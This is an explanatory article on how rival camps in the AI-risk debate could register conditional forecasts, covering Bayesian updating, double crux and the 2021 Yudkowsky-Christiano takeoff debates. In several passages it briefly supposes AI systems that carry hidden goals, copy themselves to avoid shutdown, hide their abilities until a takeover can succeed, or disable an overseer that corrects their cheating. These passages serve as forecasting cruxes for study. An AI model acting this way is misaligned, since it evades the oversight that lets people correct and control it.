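# Eliciting and pre-registering conditional predictions from rival camps on AI risk

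## What a conditional prediction is and how it can test a view of AI risk

Researchers, forecasters and public figures disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, which means roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Their estimates range from near certainty to less than one in a million, and long debate has barely narrowed that range. New AI systems have not settled the disagreement either, because people on both sides can usually fit a new system to their view once they have seen it.

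Over the past decade, several groups have tried to get the two sides to commit themselves earlier by asking them, before an event, how probable they think it is and how much it would change their minds. The second answer is a conditional prediction, or conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event assuming another happens. For instance, someone might put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, but say they would raise it to 12% if independent testers found by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown.

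### The two camps

The concerned camp, or the pessimists, put a high probability on an AI-caused existential catastrophe, while the skeptical camp, or the optimists, put a low one. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) compared the forecasts of two such groups for the Forecasting Research Institute. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% probability of catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions.

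These skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88% among the concerned participants. But they expected the consequences to come far more slowly. The median skeptic predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant predicted 2045. The groups were fairly close on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics.

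The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

Views vary within each camp. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is worried enough about AI to work on it, estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 in a 2021 report and more than doubled that figure soon afterwards. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) contrasts this with the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad later thought even that was too high, and doubted that estimating the risk makes methodological sense.

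Skeptics have different reasons for their low estimates of AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who held that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other known threats outweigh AI takeover. Two called the doom scenarios invalid speculation, and two thought the danger too distant to be urgent. Some skeptics expect alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, to be easy, while others expect it to be hard but think people can control a misaligned system anyway. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, skeptics probably share the expectation that engineers will build, test and fix superhuman AI as they have every other technology.

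Some observers doubt that the dispute is really about AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces it to contrasting views of history and of how technology changes. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, attributes the split to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If that is right, no single test will bring everyone to agreement. But people with different outlooks presumably expect different things to happen, and those expectations can be tested whatever mood produced them.

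### Why explaining a result afterwards settles little

Suppose a company tests a new model for deception and finds none. A skeptic takes this as a sign that ordinary engineering works. A pessimist answers that the model is still too weak to deceive anyone, or already good enough to hide it. If the testers do find deception, the pessimist sees the problem they have been warning of for years. The skeptic replies that the test was artificial and that the engineers caught the problem in time, which is how technologies become safe.

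Any of these replies might be correct, but a person who would have counted either result as support is making an error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known members of the concerned camp, illustrates it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) with an account of witch trials written by the priest Friedrich Spee in 1631. Spee described how witch-hunters reasoned that an accused woman who had led an evil life was guilty, and that one who had led a good life was also guilty, since witches take care to appear virtuous. An onlooker at any one trial would hear only one of these arguments. Writing the prediction down beforehand shows whether someone would treat opposite results as support for the same view.

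Both camps can be accused of holding unfalsifiable views. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions about future superintelligence but not about earlier systems. Carlsmith, from the worried side, recalls someone in 2018 who would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only theory as a reason for comfort. Carlsmith is equally critical of skeptics who say they will start worrying when the experts do, because they should already have a probability that the experts will, and their current estimate of the risk should reflect it.

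### Degrees of belief, odds and the likelihood ratio

A 20% probability of catastrophe this century is a degree of belief, or credence, because we can't repeat the century to measure a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties credences to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. If they also have a credence of 0.30 that the claim is false, they should be willing to pay $30 for the opposite ticket. The two tickets cost $105 together, but exactly one of them will pay $100, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Dutch book arguments like this one are the best-known reason for holding that credences must obey the laws of probability.

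Bayes' rule tells a person how to change credences when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 75% becomes 3 to 1:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. Suppose the pessimists give an observation a 60% chance of happening by 2030 and the optimists give it 20%. A reader who has no idea which camp understands AI better starts at even odds, 1 to 1. If the observation happens, the ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the reader now gives the pessimists a 75% chance of being right. If it doesn't happen by 2030, the ratio is 40/80, or 1/2, because the camps gave 40% and 80% to its not happening. The odds become 1 to 2, and the reader gives the pessimists a 33% chance.

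A reader who initially gave the pessimists only a 1% chance of being right would need four successes of this size to reach 45% and a fifth to reach 71%. This assumes the observations are independent, so that their likelihood ratios multiply. Real observations about AI rarely are. A model that does well on one hard test usually does well on the next, and Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know how strongly their questions are correlated.

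The reader's 75% is the probability that the pessimists have the better picture of AI, not the probability of catastrophe. To get the second from the first, the reader has to decide how much a camp's short-range success should increase trust in its long-range numbers. With the medians of 20% and 0.12%, a reader who trusts the camps equally and adopts their numbers unchanged starts with a probability of catastrophe of about 10%. This rises to 15% if the observation occurs and falls to about 7% if it doesn't. The calculation assumes that evidence for a camp's short-range views counts equally for its long-range views, and that the observation doesn't change the camp's own long-range number. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether a group that is right about AI in 2030 should be trusted more about 2100.

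Both camps have to give a probability for this arithmetic to work. If the pessimists say 60% and the optimists say nothing, the ratio could be anything from 0.6 upwards, so the observation might even favor the optimists. A rough answer is much better than none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that vague likelihoods can still put bounds on a ratio. If the optimists say only "less than 30%" and the predicted event happens, the ratio is above 2. The same entry sets a minimum condition for any test: two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible observation is more probable on one than on the other. If both camps say 60%, the result doesn't help a reader decide which of them to believe.

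In a laboratory, people who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree about the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) says they can do so when the hypothesis logically entails the observation, or when the observation has a known objective probability or frequency under the hypothesis. These conditions seldom hold for AI risk, so someone has to ask the camps for their likelihoods. Asking is useful because people with very different starting points may still agree on which observations would have large likelihood ratios. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a writer who worries about existential risk, counts that kind of agreement among the main uses of science.

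A correct likelihood ratio doesn't protect against hindsight. Someone who already knows the result can always build a version of their theory that gave it a 95% probability. According to *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a conference talk on statistical method, Bayesian methods have no built-in defense against this, because a hypothesis that researchers dredged from the data can go into a likelihood ratio like any other. Each camp therefore has to record and date its prediction before the result is known.

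### Three probabilities that people confuse

Here U is the ultimate question, usually whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C is a crux, a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's probability for U. In Carlsmith's example from May 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, C is whether GPT-6 turns out "scary smart". The imagined forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and gives catastrophe a 50% chance if it does and 10% if it does not.

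| Quantity | What it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | How likely is the observation? | 80% |
| P(U\|C) | If the observation happens, how likely is catastrophe? | 50% |
| P(C\|U) | If catastrophe comes, how likely is it that the observation happened too? | 95% |

The forecaster never has to state the last figure, because it follows from the others:

P(C|U) = P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U)

Here P(U) is 42%, for reasons that come below, so the result is 0.80 × 0.50 / 0.42, or about 95%.

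People have long confused the last two rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses American deaths in 2000 to show how far apart such figures can be. About 8.2% of people aged 75 or over died that year, but 57% of the people who died were 75 or over. Similarly, even if a pessimist is right that a catastrophe would almost certainly involve a very capable model, it doesn't follow that such a model makes catastrophe almost certain. Carlsmith's forecaster would also expect the scary-smart model in 69% of the futures without a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio for U is 95/69, or only about 1.4.

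The 60% and 20% in the earlier example were the two camps' values for P(C). Checking them against the observation tests which camp is the better guide. How that observation changes one person's probability of catastrophe depends on that person's own P(U|C).

### Why the numbers have to balance

The 42% comes from a rule that ties a person's present view to the views they would hold later:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

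With Carlsmith's figures, this is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42. A forecaster who gave these conditional answers and put the overall risk at 10% would contradict themselves.

Applying the rule can reveal real mistakes. Carlsmith's 2021 report gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070, which, with the 5% for catastrophe, implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. Carlsmith had not noticed this, and on reflection expected to be much more frightened than that when facing a machine that surpassed humans in science and strategy. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a post on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, uses the rule to elicit experts' views. An expert who first says 10% for U then answers three easier questions, P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C), and finds that the answers imply 13%. Hickman considers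 the mismatch useful because it shows that the expert learned something by thinking about C.

It also follows that nobody can coherently expect evidence to raise their probability on average, because their current probability must already equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its chance. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence, and concludes that a person can look for evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it.

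A rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind, although people often say otherwise. Carlsmith shows this with the same figures. The forecaster at 42% has an 80% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 20% chance of moving down by 32, so the next move will probably be upward, yet the two possible changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. Some skeptics should even expect to grow more worried for a while. Carlsmith, borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, compares them to someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8% now and will probably rise to 10% when no reassuring sign appears on the bank, although the passenger will probably survive.

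A coherent person can give at most a one-in-ten chance that their probability will ever grow tenfold, and at most a one-in-two chance that it will ever double. A skeptic at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 12% chance to ever reaching 1%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

### Whether it will happen, and what it would mean

Two people can disagree about what the answer to a crux will be, and about how high AI risk would be given each answer. Learning the answer resolves only the first disagreement. The figures below are invented.

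| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, pessimist | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| First pair, optimist | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Second pair, pessimist | 40% | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Second pair, optimist | 40% | 2% | 1% | 1.4% |

The first pair disagree only about whether C will happen. Once they know, they will agree, at either 30% or 5%. The second pair think C is equally likely but disagree about what it would show. If C happens, the gap between them grows from about 21 points to 38, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 9. On average, the gap doesn't change. C is therefore a poor question for them to bet on, but perhaps a good one to discuss.

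Most real disputes mix the two. The Forecasting Research Institute has a measure for each. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to reduce their own uncertainty about U, and value of discrimination is how much the answer would shrink or widen the gap between two people. Hickman points out that neither measure captures cases where one person considers a factor that the other never has, or treats as a single question what the other sees as two. He suggests that each forecaster fill in the other's set of questions before they argue about the answers.

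### What a pre-registration has to fix

Pre-registration means recording a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. It is common in psychology, sometimes as part of an adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) examines whether political ideology goes with rigid belief. The collaborators agreed to measure rigidity as less updating in response to evidence, and pre-registered two studies with 6,181 participants to test three rival hypotheses. A prediction about AI needs the same care over the wording, the date, the judge, the probabilities and the promised update.

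The wording has to let an outsider settle the question, which is harder than it looks. After Rosenberg and colleagues published their questions, one reader could not tell whether a criterion about self-copying AI required breaking into secured private computing clusters or only that surviving copies restart the ones somebody has switched off. The reader thought breaking into the clusters would take a team of human engineers. Which camp wins could therefore depend on how the criterion is read. A named judge helps with cases the wording missed, provided both sides accept the judge before they know the result. The date keeps a prediction from staying unresolved indefinitely.

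As explained above, both camps must give probabilities. A percentage alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. Two forecasters who both say 10% may answer those two questions very differently.

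The promised update is a camp's P(U|C) and P(U|not C), written down in advance. Without it, a camp whose prediction fails can claim that the question never mattered. People will sometimes have good reasons to break the promise. Carlsmith imagines someone who expects their probability to be 20% after seeing a frighteningly capable model, but finds that it is 50% once they see the model. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number rather than defending the old one to stay consistent. If the 20% is on record, other people can at least see that the change was larger than promised, and ask whether the forecaster learned something else in the meantime or misjudged the model's importance from the start.

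## Double crux: looking for the belief that would change both minds

Before two people can register predictions, they need a question whose answer matters to both of them. Double crux is a conversation technique for finding one. Duncan Sabien published the first full description in 2016, while he was an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

Suppose one person believes A and another doesn't. A belief B is a crux for the first person if they would give up A on learning that B is false. It is a double crux if the second person thinks B is false but would accept A on learning that B is true. In Sabien's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. Once both people learn whether B is true, one of them will change sides.

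Two people with a double crux, like the first invented pair in the previous section, disagree about the answer to a question but agree on what it would mean. In a double crux, once they learn the answer, one of them would also change from believing the disputed claim to disbelieving it, or the reverse.

### The steps, applied to AI

Take an invented argument between a pessimist and an optimist about whether AI is too dangerous to develop further.

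1. They operationalize the disagreement. Sabien advises people to pick a specific case and to argue about actions rather than beliefs. The pair settle on A, that governments should ban the training of more capable models for the next two years.
2. Each lists their own cruxes separately, so that neither copies the other. The pessimist would drop A if companies were going to slow down anyway, or if safety testers could reliably detect a model with a hidden harmful goal. The optimist would accept A if other countries were sure to join the ban, or if testers could not detect such a model.
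3. They compare lists and find that both mention the testers. B is therefore that testers can't reliably detect a hidden goal, which the pessimist believes and the optimist doesn't.
4. B is still hard to check, so they look beneath it for something easier. They think of an experiment in which researchers give ten models a hidden goal, mix them with ordinary models, and ask testers to find them.
5. They imagine each result and notice how they react, a step that CFAR calls resonating. The pessimist pictures the testers finding all ten models and realizes that they would still want the ban, because a more capable model might hide its goal better. The experiment isn't yet a crux for the pessimist, so they redesign it to include a series of increasingly capable models, or go back to their lists.

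### What a registered forecast adds

CFAR would count this conversation as a success as soon as the pair agreed on B as their crux, even if nobody ran the experiment. By then they would agree that there should be a ban if and only if testers can't detect hidden goals.

CFAR tells people to use numbers instead of vague words and to write their claims down. Two people can also double crux over a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. But the steps don't include stating how probable B is, stating how far each answer would move each person, setting a date, or naming a judge. Each person checks their own crux by introspection. In *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts it as progress even if the pair settle B and one of them finds that their view of A hasn't moved. If that person had registered a forecast, other people could see that they hadn't changed their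 view as they said they would.

To register the experiment, the pair would have to name a laboratory to judge it and a deadline, say the end of 2028. C could be that the testers find at least nine of the ten models. Their invented answers might be:

| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 25% | 22% | 46% | 40% |
| Optimist | 80% | 1% | 6% | 2% |

The gap between the two shrinks from 38 points to 21 if the testers succeed and grows to 40 if they fail. Neither person changes sides in either case, so C is not a crux by Sabien's definition, but an onlooker would still learn something from the result about whom to trust.

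### What happened when researchers tried

There are few public records of AI researchers using double crux. Some have held long written exchanges to find their cruxes, as Yudkowsky did with several colleagues in 2021, but these were free discussions rather than the procedure that CFAR teaches. Conjecture, an AI safety company, organized another series of debates at the end of 2022 to bring out people's positions, identify cruxes and publish the debates where possible (Miotti, 2023).

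*Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* records one of these discussions. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture wrote to each other on Slack on 11 December 2022 about why Alfour was so pessimistic. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. But Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count much of the same spending as real alignment work. Alfour agreed, and concluded that the figure was a poor proxy for their disagreement. If they had registered the two ranges without this exchange, they would probably have ended up arguing about which spending to count.

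They also disagreed about warning signs. Christiano expected AI systems to make failed takeover attempts, and thought these would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour expected a system to behave well until it believed it could win, and doubted that bad behavior in a laboratory would persuade anyone. Christiano then described a laboratory result that he thought should persuade people, in which an AI behaves well because an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats, but disables the overseer once it is capable enough, without any earlier failed attempt. Researchers could test for this, so it was probably the conversation's best candidate for a registered prediction, but the published summary gives no probability or date for it.

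The pair did find a deeper disagreement. Alfour feared that even a well-aligned AI system would become part of a larger system of machines and tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that the main technical methods wouldn't help with this, but thought it only passed the problem on to the next system. The summary doesn't report that either changed their overall outlook. One commenter on the forum LessWrong later judged that such dialogues had changed many readers' minds, but not those of the people arguing.

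*Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (Constantin, 2017) is a public account of an actual double crux, though not one about AI risk. It describes a conversation between Constantin and John Salvatier about the rationalist community, the network of people interested in better reasoning to which CFAR belongs. They agreed that their double crux was whether the community's projects to improve thinking were making progress. Salvatier thought they were, Constantin had seen no convincing evidence, and they left the question unresolved.

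### Tests of the method

Sabien acknowledges that double crux "has yet to receive formal study", but CFAR has some informal data from its workshops. Pairs picked a disagreement and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff on hand to help. Afterwards, 124 people filled in a short questionnaire, and 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

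Participants who had found a double crux gave a rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for those who hadn't. The gap was about twice as large between those who had easily found something interesting to disagree about (8.14) and those who hadn't (7.08). There was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether people's beliefs had changed or become more accurate. Many participants had also paid thousands of dollars to attend, which gave them a reason to think well of what they learned.

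In one rough comparison at a CFAR workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half of the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. Sabien reported that the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but gave no figures. Sabien also cautioned that nobody had told the other group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions, which may explain much of the result. Eli Tyre, the instructor who has done the most to develop double crux, estimates in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that about 60% of its power comes from being specific, a feature that registered forecasts share.

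### Lewis's objection

In the best-known criticism, *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that reasonable people seldom disagree because of one underlying belief. On a difficult subject, their views usually rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. An atheist may think the existence of evil is the best argument against God, but would probably remain an atheist if that argument failed. If single cruxes are rare, double cruxes must be much rarer, because two people have to share one.

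A comment on *Death by a Single Cut*, an essay about the same question, gives a simpler case. Someone believes their friend Albert has converted to Christianity. They remember Albert telling them so, and Beth says he told her too. If they find that they only dreamed the conversation with Albert, they still have Beth's word. Neither reason is a crux, although both are good evidence.

A crux can also matter more to one person than to the other. Lewis had bet money with Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change their mind substantially after losing the bet, but saw no reason why Shulman should do the same. Also, crossing 50% is often not the change of mind that matters, since 51% is much closer to 49% than to certainty. This applies to AI risk, where the median participant in each camp already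 thinks that catastrophe probably won't happen.

Lewis proposed a way to check whether a supposed crux is real. If someone would have to give up a belief if its crux were false, they can't be more confident of the belief than of the crux. Suppose a person is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad and gives as their crux that it would cause a recession, but is only 60% sure that it would. If that were a real crux, they should be at most 60% sure that raising taxes would be bad. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would fail this test, because they were just strong considerations.

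This problem is worse for skeptics because of the limit, described in the previous section, on how far a coherent person can expect their estimate to move. A coherent skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 0.24% chance to any observation that would raise it to 50%. They therefore have no crux, in Sabien's sense, that is at all likely to go against them. They can still say which observations would multiply their estimate by three or four, but they need probabilities to do so.

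Lewis recommended copying good philosophers instead of using double crux. Each person gives the considerations that most influence their view, and the two discuss these in order of how much their confidence depends on each, moving on when a topic stops being productive. Lewis thought that any benefits of double crux come from the attitudes Sabien lists as prerequisites, such as good faith and a readiness to be wrong, and that people who have those attitudes don't need the technique.

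### How the teachers replied

Tyre agreed with much of this but thought cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed, because many separate reasons can depend on one unstated assumption. A person may have plenty of evidence, from textbooks to school experiments, that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of it becomes irrelevant if they learn they are on the moon. In a similar case Tyre described, someone accepts every argument about the harm from warming but doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they think things are already so bad that only geoengineering will help. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, though mostly between CFAR's own staff.

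Sabien answered that most people don't weigh their evidence as carefully as Lewis describes, but change their minds suddenly, for one main reason, and collect the others afterwards. Sabien accepted that careful reasoners would therefore get less out of the technique. That is a large concession in the AI risk dispute, where many of the people involved have spent years assembling arguments.

Whether two people share a crux may depend as much on the structure of their arguments as on the care behind them. As one reader of Sabien's handbook chapter pointed out, if one person's belief needs several things to be true together, the person who denies it often has several independent reasons, any of which would be enough. A pessimist whose argument needs all six of its steps has six cruxes, but a skeptic who doubts every step may have none, because they could give up any one doubt and still reject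 the conclusion. The positions are reversed when the pessimist sees many separate routes to disaster, since ruling out one route leaves the others.

The teachers also narrowed their claims about where the method works. Dan, who evaluated CFAR's workshops, expected it to be especially useful for questions such as what two co-founders should concentrate on, and Tyre thought it worked best for people with similar goals who are deciding what to do. When a belief rests on many reasons, Tyre has a facilitator list them all and take the pair through them one at a time, which is close to what Lewis proposed. *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre's simplified version from 2020, also uses a facilitator, so that beginners don't have to examine their own beliefs while also steering the conversation.

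In the argument with Lewis, Sabien said in advance how different findings would affect their view of the technique. Sabien would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, would lean towards dropping it at 10–25%, and would be confused by anything lower. Years later, in the discussion under the handbook chapter, a defender of the method, drawing on CFAR's experience, estimated that a belief has a single main crux about a third of the time. The reader who had raised the point about structure calculated that both people would then have one in roughly a tenth of disagreements, and would share it in perhaps 5%. The defender thought 5% sounded about right, and said that CFAR had come to rely more on the spirit of double crux than on the literal procedure. The 49% from the workshops suggests that many pairs had accepted something looser than Sabien's definition.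 A low figure would also fit what the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023, when it asked the two camps on AI risk for their most important cruxes and the lists barely overlapped.

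## The 2021 debates between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of long written conversations with other researchers about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They talked on Discord, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the transcripts. Two of the researchers pressed Yudkowsky for predictions. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had already got right, and Paul Christiano wanted to bet against Yudkowsky. Both took the danger from AI seriously, so the debates were largely within the camp worried about AI risk. Even so, Christiano and Yudkowsky needed months to find one question about the near future that they were willing to bet on.

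### Ngo asks what the theory has predicted

Yudkowsky argues that anything that reliably achieves difficult goals has to choose its actions for their consequences. In his view, the better it does this, the more it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He concludes that powerful AI systems will be hard to control, whatever method people use to build them.

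On 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing the difference between shallow problem-solving, such as memorizing patterns, and a deeper kind that carries over to new fields. In their next conversation, they discussed Ngo's suspicion that Yudkowsky was wrong about goal-directed behavior and about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, using the abilities it gained from each redesign to make the next. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement had focused too much on one abstract idea.

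People usually come to trust an abstract theory when it predicts something they wouldn't otherwise have expected. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether expected utility theory had made any nontrivial predictions. One reader of the transcript thought Yudkowsky leaned towards yes and Ngo towards no, and asked how much such predictions should count compared with a theory's simplicity and elegance.

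Another reader offered an example. Some bacteria can convert one nutrient into another and back again. If they use their resources as efficiently as the theory implies, they should suppress one process rather than waste energy running both. The reader hadn't seen any experiments on this, so it was a real advance prediction. But Ngo had no obvious reason to expect otherwise, so an experiment would do little to show which man was right about AI.

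The pair also discussed GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had made it mainly by training a much larger version of an earlier model, and Ngo asked whether its abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. According to Ngo and Yudkowsky's record, Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which was similar to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. Amodei worked on the GPT models at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. But Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that the same design would match a human if it had 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

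Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions of his own between about 2008 and 2015. Yudkowsky showed his attitude to this kind of question in a conversation on 21 September with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. When Christiano complained that Yudkowsky avoided predictions about the years before AI transforms the world, Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days". He thought claiming any knowledge of the future was daring enough. His confident claims were about what happens once AI far exceeds human ability.

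Yudkowsky did claim some past success at prediction. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, and he thought events had since supported his own side. In his conversation with Christiano on 14 September, he added that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in that direction than he had predicted, and counted this as a mistake of his own. A critic on LessWrong later objected that nobody could score such successes, because Yudkowsky hadn't specified in advance what would count as one.

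### Two pictures of takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow takeoff would give people time to test AI systems slightly weaker than themselves and to involve governments. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have to finish their safety work before they could test it on the systems it was meant for.

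In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expressed the gradual view as a measurable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. If Christiano is right, there will be several years in which AI is plainly transforming the economy and people can still respond. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

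Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an extraordinarily useful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He accepted that sudden leaps happen, but mostly in areas where few people are working. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, got so far ahead partly because a large laboratory took on a problem that individual programmers had worked on. Christiano expected that by the time AI can transform the world, companies will have invested trillions of dollars in it and already found the easy improvements.

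Yudkowsky went through this essay almost line by line before he and Christiano talked. He said he expected economic growth of 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. He agreed that the fatal system would have predecessors, but he didn't think that a predecessor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but haven't got a tenth of the way to the moon. Another example was a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies down if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but runs away if each produces 1.001.

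He also thought that regulators would keep weaker AI systems from having much effect on the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went into getting permission to sell it, so faster design would barely raise world output. An AI that wanted to take over would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it was sure of success.

Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution hadn't been selecting animals for their ability to do science or invent things, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful. If a small change would make AI far more useful, he argued, companies should find that change early, while AI is still weak.

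Cotra helped Yudkowsky and Christiano state their disagreement directly. Both agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superhuman levels in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano expected years to pass between the two, and guessed that the time an AI would need was halving every year or so. At that rate, the time needed would fall from two years to two hours in about 13 years, although he expected progress to speed up once AI systems did the research. Yudkowsky thought that AI might cross a threshold and go from no self-improvement to very fast self-improvement. Nobody could measure this in 2021, because no AI could improve itself unaided, so they needed something they could observe sooner.

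### The search for a quantity

Christiano offered to forecast any quantity or yes-or-no question Yudkowsky chose, and Yudkowsky could then bet against the forecast. Christiano suggested revenue from language models, their scores on benchmarks, wages, the sizes of industries and the price of computing. He would make his forecasts by extending existing trends, and he expected to win.

But Yudkowsky would have extended the same trends, and was willing to predict another three years of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Christiano and colleagues then considered a prediction of Yudkowsky's own, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing the best humans at it. Yudkowsky thought this had already happened faster in Go than in chess. Christiano eagerly offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a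 median high-school student to that of a medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Yudkowsky feared that someone would collect the historical figures, Christiano would extend the shrinking trend, and the two of them would arrive at the same number.

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion, Cotra proposed that Christiano and Yudkowsky take a set of tests and bet on how many would show AI improving faster than the growth in model size implied. Yudkowsky couldn't say which trend would break, but his view implied more breaks in total than Christiano's did. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected them to argue about what counted as a break. He also thought that trends on published tests were unusually likely to continue, because developers tune their systems to do well on them. He trusted people's sense of how intelligent a model seemed more, but that is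 much harder to bet on.

Some proposed bets gave only Christiano a realistic chance of winning. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky would count that in Christiano's favor if AI was clearly the cause and the growth wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. But if it never happened, Yudkowsky could win only as the world was ending. Christiano later proposed that he would win if there were four consecutive years of such growth before 2045, and Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for that to be possible, though even Christiano found this unsatisfying.

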